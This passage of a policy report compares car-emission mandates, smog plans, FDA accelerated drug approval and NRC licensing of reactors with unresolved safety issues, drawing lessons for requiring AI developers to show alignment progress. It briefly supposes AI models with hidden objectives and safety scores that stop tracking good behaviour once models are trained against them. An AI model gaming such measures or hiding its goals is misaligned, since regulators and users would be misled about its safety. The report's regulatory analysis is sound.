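Electric cars were already on sale in large numbers when CARB adopted the 100% target for 2035, and the rule depended more on political support than on invention. California needs an EPA waiver from federal law to set stricter car standards than the national ones. The EPA has granted more than 75 of these waivers, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026).

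In 2025 Congress cancelled the waiver for the 2035 rule and two other waivers, for trucks and heavy-duty engines. It used the Congressional Review Act, which allows the Senate to repeal a federal regulation by simple majority rather than the 60 votes most bills need. President Trump signed the three resolutions on 12 June, and California and ten other states sued the same day. The states argue that a waiver is a decision on one state's request, so it is not a regulation. The Senate Parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, which advise Congress, had reached the same view, according to the complaint summarised in the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*.

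The states may still lose. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said that some of their claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. In July, an appeals court ruled that three trade groups for carmakers and dealers were entitled to join the case, which was still pending in September.

California has done better in a second dispute. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers for possible repeal, including one from 2009. Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the move on 2 September and accused the agency of "gamesmanship". Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that if the administration succeeded, California would be barred indefinitely from regulating car exhaust, and a later president could not easily restore the power.

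Even if California wins its case over the 2035 rule, the quotas might not return quickly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers, has asked CARB to wait in that case until at least the start of the second full model year before bringing them back. The mandate survived 35 years of technical doubt, revision and litigation before Congress suspended its most ambitious version through a procedure unrelated to whether carmakers could meet it. A requirement for AI developers to show progress would probably also need to last through several changes of government.

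### Steady cuts in smog

Congress set its own schedule for reducing smog in Los Angeles. The main ingredient of smog is ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides and fumes from fuels, paints and solvents react in sunlight. A region with too much ozone must write a plan showing how it will meet the national limit by a fixed date. The 1990 amendments also required badly polluted regions to show "reasonable further progress" by cutting emissions 15% over the first six years and then 3% a year until they met the limit.

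A region that emitted 1,000 tons a day in 1990 would have to be down to 850 by 1996. The later 3% is a share of the original 1,000 tons, so the region would then have to cut another 30 tons a day each year, averaged over three-year periods, reaching 760 tons in 1999 and 430 in 2010. It would also have to offset any growth. If new traffic and factories would have added 100 tons a day by 1996, the region would need to cut 250 tons to reach 850.

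This is probably the closest that existing law comes to a general duty to make measurable progress. Officials can spot a region that is falling behind long before the final deadline, and the region can choose the cheapest cuts. But this depends on a common unit of measurement, which lets officials add tons cut at a refinery to tons cut from trucks. Nobody knows how to add up alignment progress in this way, for example by combining a better honesty test with a better probe of a model's internal workings.

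Tons of emissions are also only a surrogate for clean air. Officials mostly estimate them from records of vehicles, fuel and equipment, and ozone does not fall in proportion to them. Officials in the South Coast, the region around Los Angeles, found that cutting nitrogen oxides would help the region more than cutting fumes. In smog control, though, anyone can check the surrogate against the real goal by measuring ozone in the air.

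### Counting on technology still to come

By the 1990s, California's planners could not find enough known measures to bring Los Angeles within the ozone limit. The state's plan left the remaining measures unspecified, and CARB's 1996 staff report calls them "black box" measures. Section 182(e)(5) of the Clean Air Act allows such a plan only for regions in the worst category, "extreme".

Under the conditions in EPA (2024), a state may not use future technology to meet the progress requirements of the first ten years. It must identify the measures it is counting on, show that it cannot finish them in time for the plan, and give a schedule for developing them. It must also make an enforceable commitment to adopt backup measures, which it must submit at least three years before it plans to use the new technology. If the region later misses its target because the technology fell short, the EPA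 must order the state to use the backups as far as necessary.

On paper this is a well-designed backstop. It allows for uncertainty about invention, but requires the state to prepare for failure while there is still time to act.

The South Coast, for example, a region of more than 17 million people, had until June 2024 to meet the 1997 ozone limit, so it needed the emission cuts in place by 2023. In a plan first drawn up in 2007, CARB promised to remove 382 tons of nitrogen oxides a day. It could name measures for only 141 of those tons and left the other 241, or 63%, to new technology. The EPA approved the plan in 2012, relying on CARB's promise to submit backup measures by 2020 if the technology did not achieve the cuts.

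The EPA also approved the region's progress towards the limit, and that progress did not depend on the 241 tons. So the region could pass its interim checks with existing methods, even though most of the later cuts depended on methods it did not yet have. Alignment milestones could fail in the same way if developers met the early ones with known techniques and left the problem of aligning much more capable models until last.

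A revised plan in 2016 assigned 108 tons a day to new technology, out of the 113 that CARB promised to remove. Part of the drop from 241 came from the state recalculating how much it needed to cut, so the drop cannot all be credited to inventions. The plan described the 108 tons as "further deployment of cleaner technologies" in cars, trucks, ships, trains and aircraft. By then, money and legal power were much of what the region lacked. It wanted over $1 billion a year to help owners replace dirty equipment, but by 2019 it had raised its funding to only $200–300 million.

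### What happened to the backup plan

In December 2019 California submitted its backup plan, which divided the 108 tons as follows.

| Source of the cuts | Tons a day by 2023 | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that state and local agencies had identified | 24–26 | Some still awaited adoption |
| More money for replacing dirty equipment | 15 | The region had not secured the money |
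| Federal action on trucks, ships, trains and aircraft | 67–69 | California could not order it |

Even the first row made the plan look better than it was, because 4.2 of those tons came from correcting an earlier overcommitment on ships. More than 60% of the total consisted of reductions that the plan asked the federal government to make. Nitrogen oxide emissions in the region had fallen 70% since 1997, but those from sources under federal control had fallen only 15%. California could fairly complain that the EPA was judging a plan that had failed partly because the federal government had not regulated those sources more strictly.

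The EPA missed its July 2021 legal deadline to rule on the plan and was sued over the delay in April 2023. In February 2024 it proposed to reject the plan because a state cannot assign its own duties to the federal government, and because the plan contained no backups. The plan listed further ways to achieve the 108 tons, but nothing to fall back on if those failed too. The EPA's notice does not state how many of the 108 tons had been achieved by 2023. If the state's forecast was right, the measures it had identified would have supplied less than a quarter of them.

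Eighteen months after a final rejection, companies opening or expanding large plants would have had to cut two tons of pollution elsewhere for every ton they added. Six months later, the region would have lost federal highway money, and the EPA would have had to write its own plan. None of this happened. According to South Coast AQMD's *Contingency Measure Plan for 1997 Ozone Standard* (2024), the regional agency and CARB withdrew the backup plan on the understanding that this would prevent sanctions. All three agencies signed letters listing what each intended to do. The region was still over the limit when the June 2024 deadline passed.

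No court ruled on whether the South Coast's backups were good enough, but a federal appeals court had already made backups harder to write in *Bahr v. EPA* (2016). States must also keep ordinary backup measures ready in case they miss their progress targets or final deadline, and for years they had counted surplus cuts from rules already in force. The court ended this practice, so states had to hold new measures in reserve. The air district for the San Joaquin Valley, another of California's smoggiest regions, objects that after decades of regulation it has few measures left to reserve. In March 2026 the EPA approved backups for the valley that fell short of the recommended amount, accepting the state's reasons for not adopting more.

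The objection is serious. If a region knows a practical way to cut pollution, it should probably use it now rather than hold it in reserve in case its plan fails. A region that knows of none has nothing to reserve. The duty to have backup measures is therefore hardest to meet where the technology is most uncertain, which is where Congress wanted that protection.

### Expert review against a binding promise

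CARB's reviews produced much better information about the technology. Congress did not require an independent panel to judge whether the South Coast's future technology would arrive, and the size of the gap became clear only as the deadline approached. The drawback of the reviews was that CARB could change its own rule, as the federal safety regulator could with airbags, and CARB weakened the rule four times between 1996 and 2003.

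The smog law looked stricter, but it placed the duty on a state that neither made the engines nor controlled all their users. The penalties would also have fallen on local businesses and road projects rather than on the makers of ships, trucks and aircraft. This gave officials on both sides good reason to avoid a formal finding of failure. An AI law could avoid much of this problem by placing both the duty and the penalty on the developer.

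An alignment rule would also need a different kind of backstop. If a developer missed a milestone, requiring it to use some other alignment method would probably be as empty as the South Coast's backup plan, because nobody would have another method. A ban on training more capable models could be ready from the first day because it requires no invention. Expert reviewers could still revise a milestone that turned out to measure the wrong thing, as long as they could not lift the ban just because research was slow.

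## Drugs approved before their benefit is confirmed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after trials have shown that it helps patients. Since 1992, it has also let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs that the drugs work, provided the companies then run trials to find out whether patients benefit. The agency's main drug centre had granted 333 of these accelerated approvals by June 2025, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025).

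A drug company seeking accelerated approval already has its product but lacks proof that it works, whereas carmakers in 1970 had a test for clean exhaust but no production car that could pass it. An AI developer that believed it had aligned its model would be in much the same position as the drug company.

### A rule made for the AIDS epidemic

Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that accelerated approval began as a response to AIDS. Patients were dying while they waited for drugs to finish long trials, so the FDA looked for something doctors could measure sooner than survival. HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells. Studies of an early drug, zidovudine, gave the FDA some evidence of how changes in the CD4 count related to patients' health, and the agency approved a newer drug, didanosine, because it raised the count.

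The CD4 count was the surrogate measure here, and viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, was later used as a surrogate too. In cancer, according to *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, the most common surrogates are the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30% and the time until a tumour grows or the patient dies.

The FDA approved didanosine before it had a formal procedure for such cases. It set one out in December 1992, in the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992):

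1. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments.
2. The company must show in well-controlled studies that the drug improves a surrogate measure, and that this surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.
3. After approval, the company must run further trials to confirm the benefit. The FDA expected that these trials would usually have started already.
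4. If the trials fail, or the company does not pursue them with due diligence, the FDA can withdraw the drug through an expedited procedure.

Leber, one of the FDA's own division directors, objected that the rule would rely on "the speculations of experts", as Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act* reports. The FDA replied that a surrogate would need real scientific support but conceded that deciding how much was "inevitably a matter of judgment".

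Another critic wanted fixed criteria, including that the patients whose surrogate improved most should also show the greatest improvement in health. The FDA declined because nobody could have such evidence for the first effective drug against a disease. Surrogates are therefore hardest to check where no treatment has ever worked, which is also the situation with aligning models much more capable than today's.

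### The heart drugs that passed their surrogate test

In the 1992 rule, the FDA cited the best-known case of a misleading surrogate, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Many heart attack survivors have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasonably hoped that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. Two such drugs, flecainide and encainide, reached the US market in 1986 and 1987. By April 1989, their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them (Maloney, 1989).

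The National Institutes of Health had started to test this hope in June 1987. The trial's register entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes a plan to randomise 4,400 heart attack survivors at 27 medical centres. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to see whether any suppressed the extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them the drug or a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had entered it. These patients had already done well on the surrogate, which should have given the drugs their best chance of showing a benefit.

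The investigators stopped the test of encainide and flecainide after following patients for ten months on average. In the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on the two drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeats, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent, came to 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped early because of excess deaths.

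According to the FDA, a surrogate can fail in two ways. It may correlate with the outcome without causing it, so that changing the surrogate does not change the outcome. Or the drug may do harm in a way that the surrogate does not measure. In CAST, the extra beats were a warning sign and the drugs suppressed them, but more patients died. Kaltenboeck and colleagues conclude from the research on surrogates that a surrogate must predict how the outcome changes after treatment, as well as correlate with it. Similarly, a score that tracks good behaviour in AI models might stop doing so once developers train models to improve it.

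The drugs could more than double the risk of death for heart attack survivors without visibly affecting national death rates. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide* compared sales of this class of drugs with national death rates from coronary disease. Sales rose, then fell by 75% after CAST, while the death rate continued its earlier downward trend throughout. Similarly, when an AI developer points to millions of users and no obvious disaster, that should not count for much as evidence of safety.

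### Late trials and weak confirmation

Accelerated approval relies on companies to finish trials whose results could force their own products off the market. They earn money from sales in the meantime, so a company that expects a bad result has little reason to hurry.

In the 2022 report *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992. Of these, 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials. However, the 35 cases are only about one in eight of all the approvals, and a trial can run late unintentionally.

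Sometimes approving a drug makes its confirmatory trial harder to complete. The FDA approved Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, in 2009, before its confirmatory trials started. As the drug became part of normal care, it grew harder to recruit patients for a trial in which they might not receive it. The company had also failed to settle on a dose to test in combination with other treatment, and in 2019 the drug passed to another manufacturer. Kaltenboeck and colleagues expect the confirmatory trial to finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

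Trials that do finish often leave open whether a drug helps patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals the FDA granted between 2013 and 2017, each for one drug in one type of cancer. Within five years, trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 cases (43%), according to The ASCO Post's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years*. Trials had shown no such benefit in another 19 cases, and the other seven had no results yet, according to Maestro Database's summary of the study (2024).

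The FDA granted full approval more often than trials showed a benefit in survival or quality of life. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 22% of the 46 had left the market and 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years. The other 29 had received full approval. Only 20 had shown such a benefit, so at least nine must have received full approval without one. This is possible because the FDA often accepts another surrogate measure as confirmation. Of the 48 conversions to full approval that Liu and colleagues examined, 29 relied on surrogate measures.

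Some of these drugs may still extend life. Many cancer trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which is humane but makes a difference in survival harder to detect.

In 1992 the FDA called it a "groundless" fear that surrogates would become the normal way to bring drugs to market, but in cancer this has largely happened. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were ordinary approvals that extended a drug to further uses on the basis of surrogates. An ordinary approval carries no duty to confirm the benefit later, so a company that gets one on a surrogate may never have to show that the drug benefits patients.

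Early access has also done a lot of good. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2022 it had given 911,000 cancer patients 263,000 extra years of life in total, or about three and a half months per patient. The gains were probably very uneven. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020 and found evidence of longer survival for 27, no such evidence for 30, and an unknown effect for 33.

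### Makena and Aduhelm

A drug could stay on the market for years even after a trial clearly failed to show a benefit. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011 because it appeared to reduce births before 37 weeks, a surrogate for healthier babies. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the withdrawal took 30 months from proposal to decision, the longest of the three that companies have contested.

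The FDA's 2021 approval of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, raised a different problem. Accelerated approval is meant for drugs whose benefit nobody has yet had time to measure, but Biogen, the manufacturer, had already measured Aduhelm's benefit, and the result was unconvincing. The FDA's outside advisers voted against approving the drug because the evidence that it helped patients was too weak. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, on the grounds that the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains.

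Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, and Medicare decided to pay only under a scheme that required more evidence. Managed Healthcare Executive (2022) reports that the confirmatory trial was due to finish in October 2026, more than five years after approval. Biogen abandoned both the drug and the trial in 2024, so Aduhelm's benefit was never confirmed or ruled out.

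Amyloid has a mixed record as a surrogate. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count eight antibodies against amyloid that companies tested in large trials. The antibodies cleared the protein well, but only two, donanemab and lecanemab, showed any sign of slowing patients' mental decline.

Regulators under pressure can also interpret "reasonably likely" very loosely. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost none of a muscle protein called dystrophin. In 2016 the FDA was considering Exondys 51, a drug that makes the body produce a shortened version of the protein. Key staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level for a benefit to be reasonably likely. The trials showed less than 1%, but the agency approved the drug anyway. Sarepta, the manufacturer, missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

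Such cases seem to be a minority. The inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, according to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. The FDA had approved all three over the objections of its own reviewers, its advisers or both. Two of the drugs have since left the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is late.

### The reform of December 2022

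Congress responded to Aduhelm and the late trials with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022. The act kept the "reasonably likely" test but let the FDA require confirmatory trials to be under way before approval and set enrolment targets and other milestones for them. It also made companies report on their progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA gained a quicker way to withdraw drugs, and it can withdraw approval from a company that neglects its milestones even if no trial has failed.

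The law left the FDA to decide when a trial is "underway". The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (January 2025) proposed three conditions. The trial must have a realistic completion date, it must have started to enrol patients, and the company's progress and plans must give good reason to expect it to finish on time. The company should propose benchmarks in advance, such as the number of patients recruited or hospitals taking part. If approval is likely to leave the trial short of volunteers, the FDA may require the company to finish enrolment first.

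The guidance allows exceptions for some rare diseases, and the FDA soon made one. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 Americans. The manufacturer had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive on approval. Enrolment in the trial did not have to begin until early 2026. The agency's flexibility is understandable with so few patients, but a small company that cannot afford the trial before approval may not be able to afford it afterwards.

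### Whether the delays have shrunk

Starting the confirmatory trial before accelerated approval probably helps. FDA data on cancer drugs show that full approval came nearly two years sooner when the trial was already running, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Says Confirmatory Trials Should Start Before Accelerated Approval*. Some of that gap may exist because companies with more money or a more promising drug can more easily start early.

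The overall average wait for full approval has also fallen. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* reports a mean of 57.0 months for 1992 to 2014 and 37.8 months for 2015 to 2025. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a similar fall for cancer drugs, from 4.3 years to 2.3, while the time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2.

These figures are weaker evidence for the reform than they look, because they leave out drugs whose trials are still running. A drug approved in 2023 can enter the average only if its trial finished quickly, so recent waits would look short even if nothing had improved. Both comparisons also begin the later period about eight years before Congress acted. The trend is mixed, too. Among the approvals from 2013 to 2017 that Liu and colleagues studied, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, but the time to full approval rose from 1.6 years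 to 3.6, according to AACR.

Withdrawals have become more common. Six cancer approvals were withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 have been since, mostly because companies agreed to an FDA request. This increase also began before the reform, when the agency started to review old cancer approvals. The first contested case under the new powers, the myeloma drug Pepaxto, took seven months from proposal to withdrawal. That is much faster than Makena, but the FDA had taken only 11 months to withdraw Avastin's breast cancer approval under the old procedure, in 2011. The FDA's determination seems to have mattered at least as much as the law. Repeating the inspector general's count of overdue trials would provide better evidence than any of these averages.

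Faster trials also achieve little if the regulator disregards the results. Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, Elevidys, failed on the main measure in its confirmatory trial. Treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA still granted full approval for boys who could walk, citing secondary measures that families considered meaningful. Several patients later died of liver failure.

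### Permission that expires

The European Union puts more of the burden on the company. Its conditional marketing authorisation, which dates from 2006, lasts one year. To renew it, the company must apply and report on the studies it still owes. Regulators can keep renewing it, so a late trial does not automatically end sales. But if nobody acts, the authorisation lapses, whereas a US accelerated approval continues until someone withdraws it.

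In 2023, China's regulator proposed that companies should generally finish confirmatory trials within four years, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. The FDA had allowed more than five years for 34.2% of the US trials in the same comparison. A uniform deadline is easier to enforce, but some cancers progress so slowly that four years may not be enough for a trial to show a difference.

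An AI regulator could copy several of these rules. It could require a developer to have its next round of alignment tests funded, staffed and under way before releasing a model, because the regulator has the most leverage then. It could also make its approval of the model expire unless the developer produces the results.

Timing would be a problem, however. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found a median of 3.1 years between accelerated and full approval. An AI developer will have replaced its model several times in that period, while a drug stays the same. Drug trials also mainly put at risk seriously ill people who have agreed to take part, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

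The larger difference is that medicine has a final test. The CAST investigators settled their question by assigning patients at random and counting the deaths. In guidance drafted in December 2024, the FDA said it would not consider accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial was not feasible, according to RAPS's *Accelerated approval*. By that standard, a highly capable AI model would not qualify today. A regulator that issued a provisional permit anyway would have to keep renewing it on surrogate evidence until researchers found a conclusive test.

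## Nuclear reactors licensed with safety and waste questions open

In the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept licensing reactors while publicly listing safety problems it had not solved. The country also had no permanent disposal site for the reactors' radioactive waste. The NRC responded by reporting its progress on the safety problems and predicting that a disposal site would open in time. California instead barred new reactors until the federal government approved a proven method of disposal.

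### A list of open problems

To license a reactor, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that running it will not endanger the public. In the 1970s it did this in two stages, first issuing a construction permit and later an operating license. It could allow construction with safety questions open if it reasonably expected answers before the plant was finished. The Supreme Court had accepted this approach in 1961, according to *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 note in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law. Opponents feared that the NRC would find it very hard to refuse an operating license once the owner had paid for the plant. A federal appeals court conceded in 1979 that this might sometimes be true but would not presume it.

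Many of the open questions affected a whole class of reactors, so the NRC studied them separately from any one licence. On 13 December 1977 Congress ordered it to produce a plan for "unresolved safety issues" by 1 January 1978 and to report on progress every year (U.S. Code, *Unresolved safety issues plan*, 2021). The NRC met the deadline because it already had a programme for studying such issues. The law set no penalty for slow progress and did not restrict licensing while the issues remained unresolved.

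The plan listed 133 issues. In June 1978 the campaigners Ralph Nader and John Abbotts asked the NRC not to license any plant until it had resolved every significant safety issue relevant to that plant. They calculated that the agency would need until 1985 to deal with the 113 issues it ranked highest. If it then found that plants needed changes, it would have to exempt those already built or make their owners rebuild them.

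The NRC's staff recommended refusing. Their *Proposed Reply to Messrs. Nader and Abbotts* (Case, 1978) argued that only about 40 of the issues raised the question of stricter safety requirements. Others concerned the environment, better guidance or looser rules. The staff also assessed each new concern when it arose and sometimes acted at once. In 1975, for example, they made some reactors run at reduced power because of worn parts.

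By January 1979 the NRC had cut the list to 17 "unresolved safety issues". Each raised important questions about existing safety requirements, had no final solution, and involved conditions unlikely to be acceptable over a plant's lifetime. In other words, the staff thought the plants could run for now, but not for decades, without a solution. An AI regulator could make a similar judgement about a model but would need to revisit it much sooner, because each new generation of models can do more harm if the problem remains.

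Robert Pollard, a former NRC employee, called the methods used to shorten the list "disingenuous". Some shortening was reasonable, since many of the 133 issues had little to do with safety requirements, but his suspicion is understandable because the agency was deciding which of its own problems to report as serious. The agency also used "resolved" loosely. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1977), the NRC's panel of expert advisers, explained that some items were resolved only administratively, with the technical evaluation and the repairs still to come. A law on alignment would need to define a resolved problem as one with a tested solution already in use.

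### The River Bend decision

In November 1977, an NRC appeal board considered an application to build two reactors at River Bend in Louisiana. It ruled that the staff's safety report for each plant must explain how every significant unresolved issue affected that plant. Schwencer (1981), in *Requests for Additional Information Regarding the Status of Unresolved Safety Issues*, quotes three grounds that could support a licence despite an open issue:

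1. The problem has already been solved for this particular reactor.
2. There is a reasonable basis for expecting a satisfactory solution before the reactor starts.
3. The problem will not affect safety until the reactor has run for several years. If nobody has solved it by then, there will be other ways to avoid undue risk, and the plant may have to stop.

The NRC applied this reasoning in its 1981 review of Grand Gulf, a plant in Mississippi. The staff considered 12 open issues and decided that the plant could run safely with 11 of them unresolved. They had not finished reviewing the other one. One of the 11 was that insulation torn off by a burst pipe could clog the emergency cooling pumps. The staff thought this very unlikely, because debris that reached the pool of cooling water would tend to sink below the pump intakes. In 1992, seven years after the NRC closed the issue, insulation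 clogged strainers in the pool of a similar type of reactor at Barsebäck in Sweden. The staff's written reasons could still be wrong, but they gave engineers something specific to check.

The River Bend rule was also fairly easy to satisfy. It covered only issues with "potentially significant public safety implications", and the staff avoided it for most issues by classifying them as less serious. In 1978 another NRC board, reviewing the planned Yellow Creek plant in Mississippi, accepted that classification without checking it independently. By then the three grounds had become seven, and one was that the problem was too unlikely to be credible. Local opponents who wanted to contest an issue had to show that it posed a special danger at their plant.

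If nobody contested an operating licence, there might be no hearing. An NRC lawyer conceded, at a meeting recorded in the agency's *Discussion of Sua Sponte Review Standards* (1978), that an issue left open at the construction stage might never come before a licensing board again. He guessed that opponents contested about 70% of operating licences.

An AI developer would struggle to use any of the three grounds for a very capable model that might have a hidden objective. It could not show that it had solved the problem, and any claim that a solution was coming would be a guess about how research would go. The third ground might work for a weaker model, if the developer could show that the model could not cause serious harm and could be withdrawn later.

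### Fifteen years on one issue

When a pump fails or a valve closes unexpectedly, a reactor may need to shut down within seconds by driving control rods into its core, which engineers call a scram. In February 1969, E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, pointed out that a single fault could disable the whole shutdown system (Lochbaum, 2018, *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, Union of Concerned Scientists).

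The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, responded in 1973 by setting a target of less than a one in 10 million chance per reactor per year that such a failure would cause a serious release of radiation. Some experts thought existing reactors already met the target, while others put the risk as high as one in 1,000. Operating experience could not settle the disagreement, because even without a single failure, 100 reactors would have to run for about 300,000 years to show with 95% confidence that they met the target.

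The NRC loosened the target tenfold in April 1978 and added the problem to its list of unresolved safety issues in January 1979. That July, *Anticipated Transients Without Scram: Will It Ever End?* (Hanauer, 1979) explained that the staff no longer considered a numerical target suitable for regulatory decisions. An outside review had found that the error ranges on such risk estimates were greatly understated. The staff would instead use engineering judgement to choose plant modifications. Hanauer thought the present risk was acceptably small but expected it to become unacceptable if nobody acted.

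Licensing continued throughout. In the Yellow Creek case, the staff predicted that they would settle the issue before the plant opened, but they did not describe it as fully as the River Bend decision required. The board took a definition of the issue from the 1973 report and ruled that this was enough. The staff's prediction was never tested because the owner never finished the plant.

In March 1980 the staff proposed a set of modifications, some due within two years. That June, operators at Browns Ferry in Alabama tried to shut down a reactor, and 76 of its 185 control rods failed to go in fully. It took four attempts and nearly 15 minutes to insert them all. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times, but they didn't notice the first failure before restarting it.

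The NRC closed the issue with a rule in June 1984, more than 15 years after Epler's warning and over five years after the NRC listed the issue. The rule required backup equipment, such as a second, independent shutdown system at some plants. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) judged the rule effective. No shutdown system had failed completely since 1984, and automatic shutdowns had fallen from about four per reactor per year to 0.5, so plants needed their shutdown systems less often.

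Lochbaum argues that the rule deserves little of the credit. Shutdowns were becoming rarer anyway as owners corrected faults, and the emergency instructions that the NRC issued after Browns Ferry and Salem did more than the rule to make the system reliable. He is probably right about much of the improvement, though the NRC had issued the rule together with a recommendation to reduce shutdowns. In 2003 the NRC's estimates of how often the system would fail still varied by a factor of about 30.

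A list of known problems also leaves out those nobody has recognised. On 27 March 1979, Pollard warned Congress that an unresolved issue or an undetected error could cause a catastrophe. Within 24 hours, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The shutdown system worked, but a relief valve stuck open for over two hours. The NRC had not applied its strictest safety requirements to that valve because a second valve could block the leak, and it had exempted the second valve because of the first. A similar valve had stuck at another plant in 1977, but the NRC had no thorough system for finding such warnings in plants' operating records. An alignment law would therefore need a way to add new problems to the list after incidents, as well as a schedule for solving the old ones.

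### Predicting a place for the waste

Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that the federal government would eventually bury it deep underground. In 1977 the commission refused to make licensing wait for proof that burial would be safe, but said it would not keep licensing reactors without reasonable confidence in eventual disposal.

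The courts made the NRC justify that confidence. The NRC had allowed two plants, Vermont Yankee and Prairie Island in Minnesota, to store more used fuel on site. In May 1979 a federal appeals court sent both decisions back to the agency, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Minnesota v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979). The agency had to consider whether a disposal or storage site elsewhere would be available by 2007–2009, when the plants' licences would expire, and if not, whether the fuel could safely stay where it was.

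In 1984 the NRC issued its "waste confidence" decision, which found reasonable assurance that an underground repository would open by 2007–2009. The NRC based those dates on the expiry of two licences, not on a construction schedule. It later changed its forecast several times.

| NRC decision | When a repository would be available | How long fuel could safely stay in storage after a reactor's licence ended |
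|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
| 2014 | No date in the rule | Indefinitely, if people maintain and replace the storage |

The NRC's longest predicted wait for a place to put nuclear waste grew from 25 years in 1984 to 35 years in 1990. Neither the agency nor any reactor owner faced a penalty for the longer wait. Reactors continued to produce waste while the government searched for a site.

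In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit struck down the 2010 version. It ruled that the NRC had to study what would happen if no repository was ever built, and look more closely at leaks and fires in storage pools. The NRC then issued no final reactor licences for two years, the only time the waste problem halted licensing nationwide. It resumed licensing after completing an environmental study and adopting a new rule, although there was still no repository.

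The 2014 rule replaced the forecast of when disposal would begin with an assessment of the environmental effects of storing waste for 60 years, for a further century and indefinitely. This was more honest than forecasting another date, but it also allowed the NRC to license reactors without predicting when disposal would begin. A court upheld the rule in 2016.

The United States still had no permanent repository for nuclear waste in 2026. Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only site that Congress has authorised, had no funding when the Congressional Research Service (2021) reviewed it. In 2026 New Jersey dropped its requirement for a waste disposal plan that met NRC standards, and it will now accept safe storage instead. The governor's office called the old requirement a standard "that cannot be met", according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting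 Pause*.

### California's fifty-year halt

California's 1976 law prohibits new nuclear plants until the state's Energy Commission finds that a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of nuclear waste exists and that the federal government has approved it. The law does not require a working repository. It exempted certain plants that were already running or under construction, so California kept some nuclear power.

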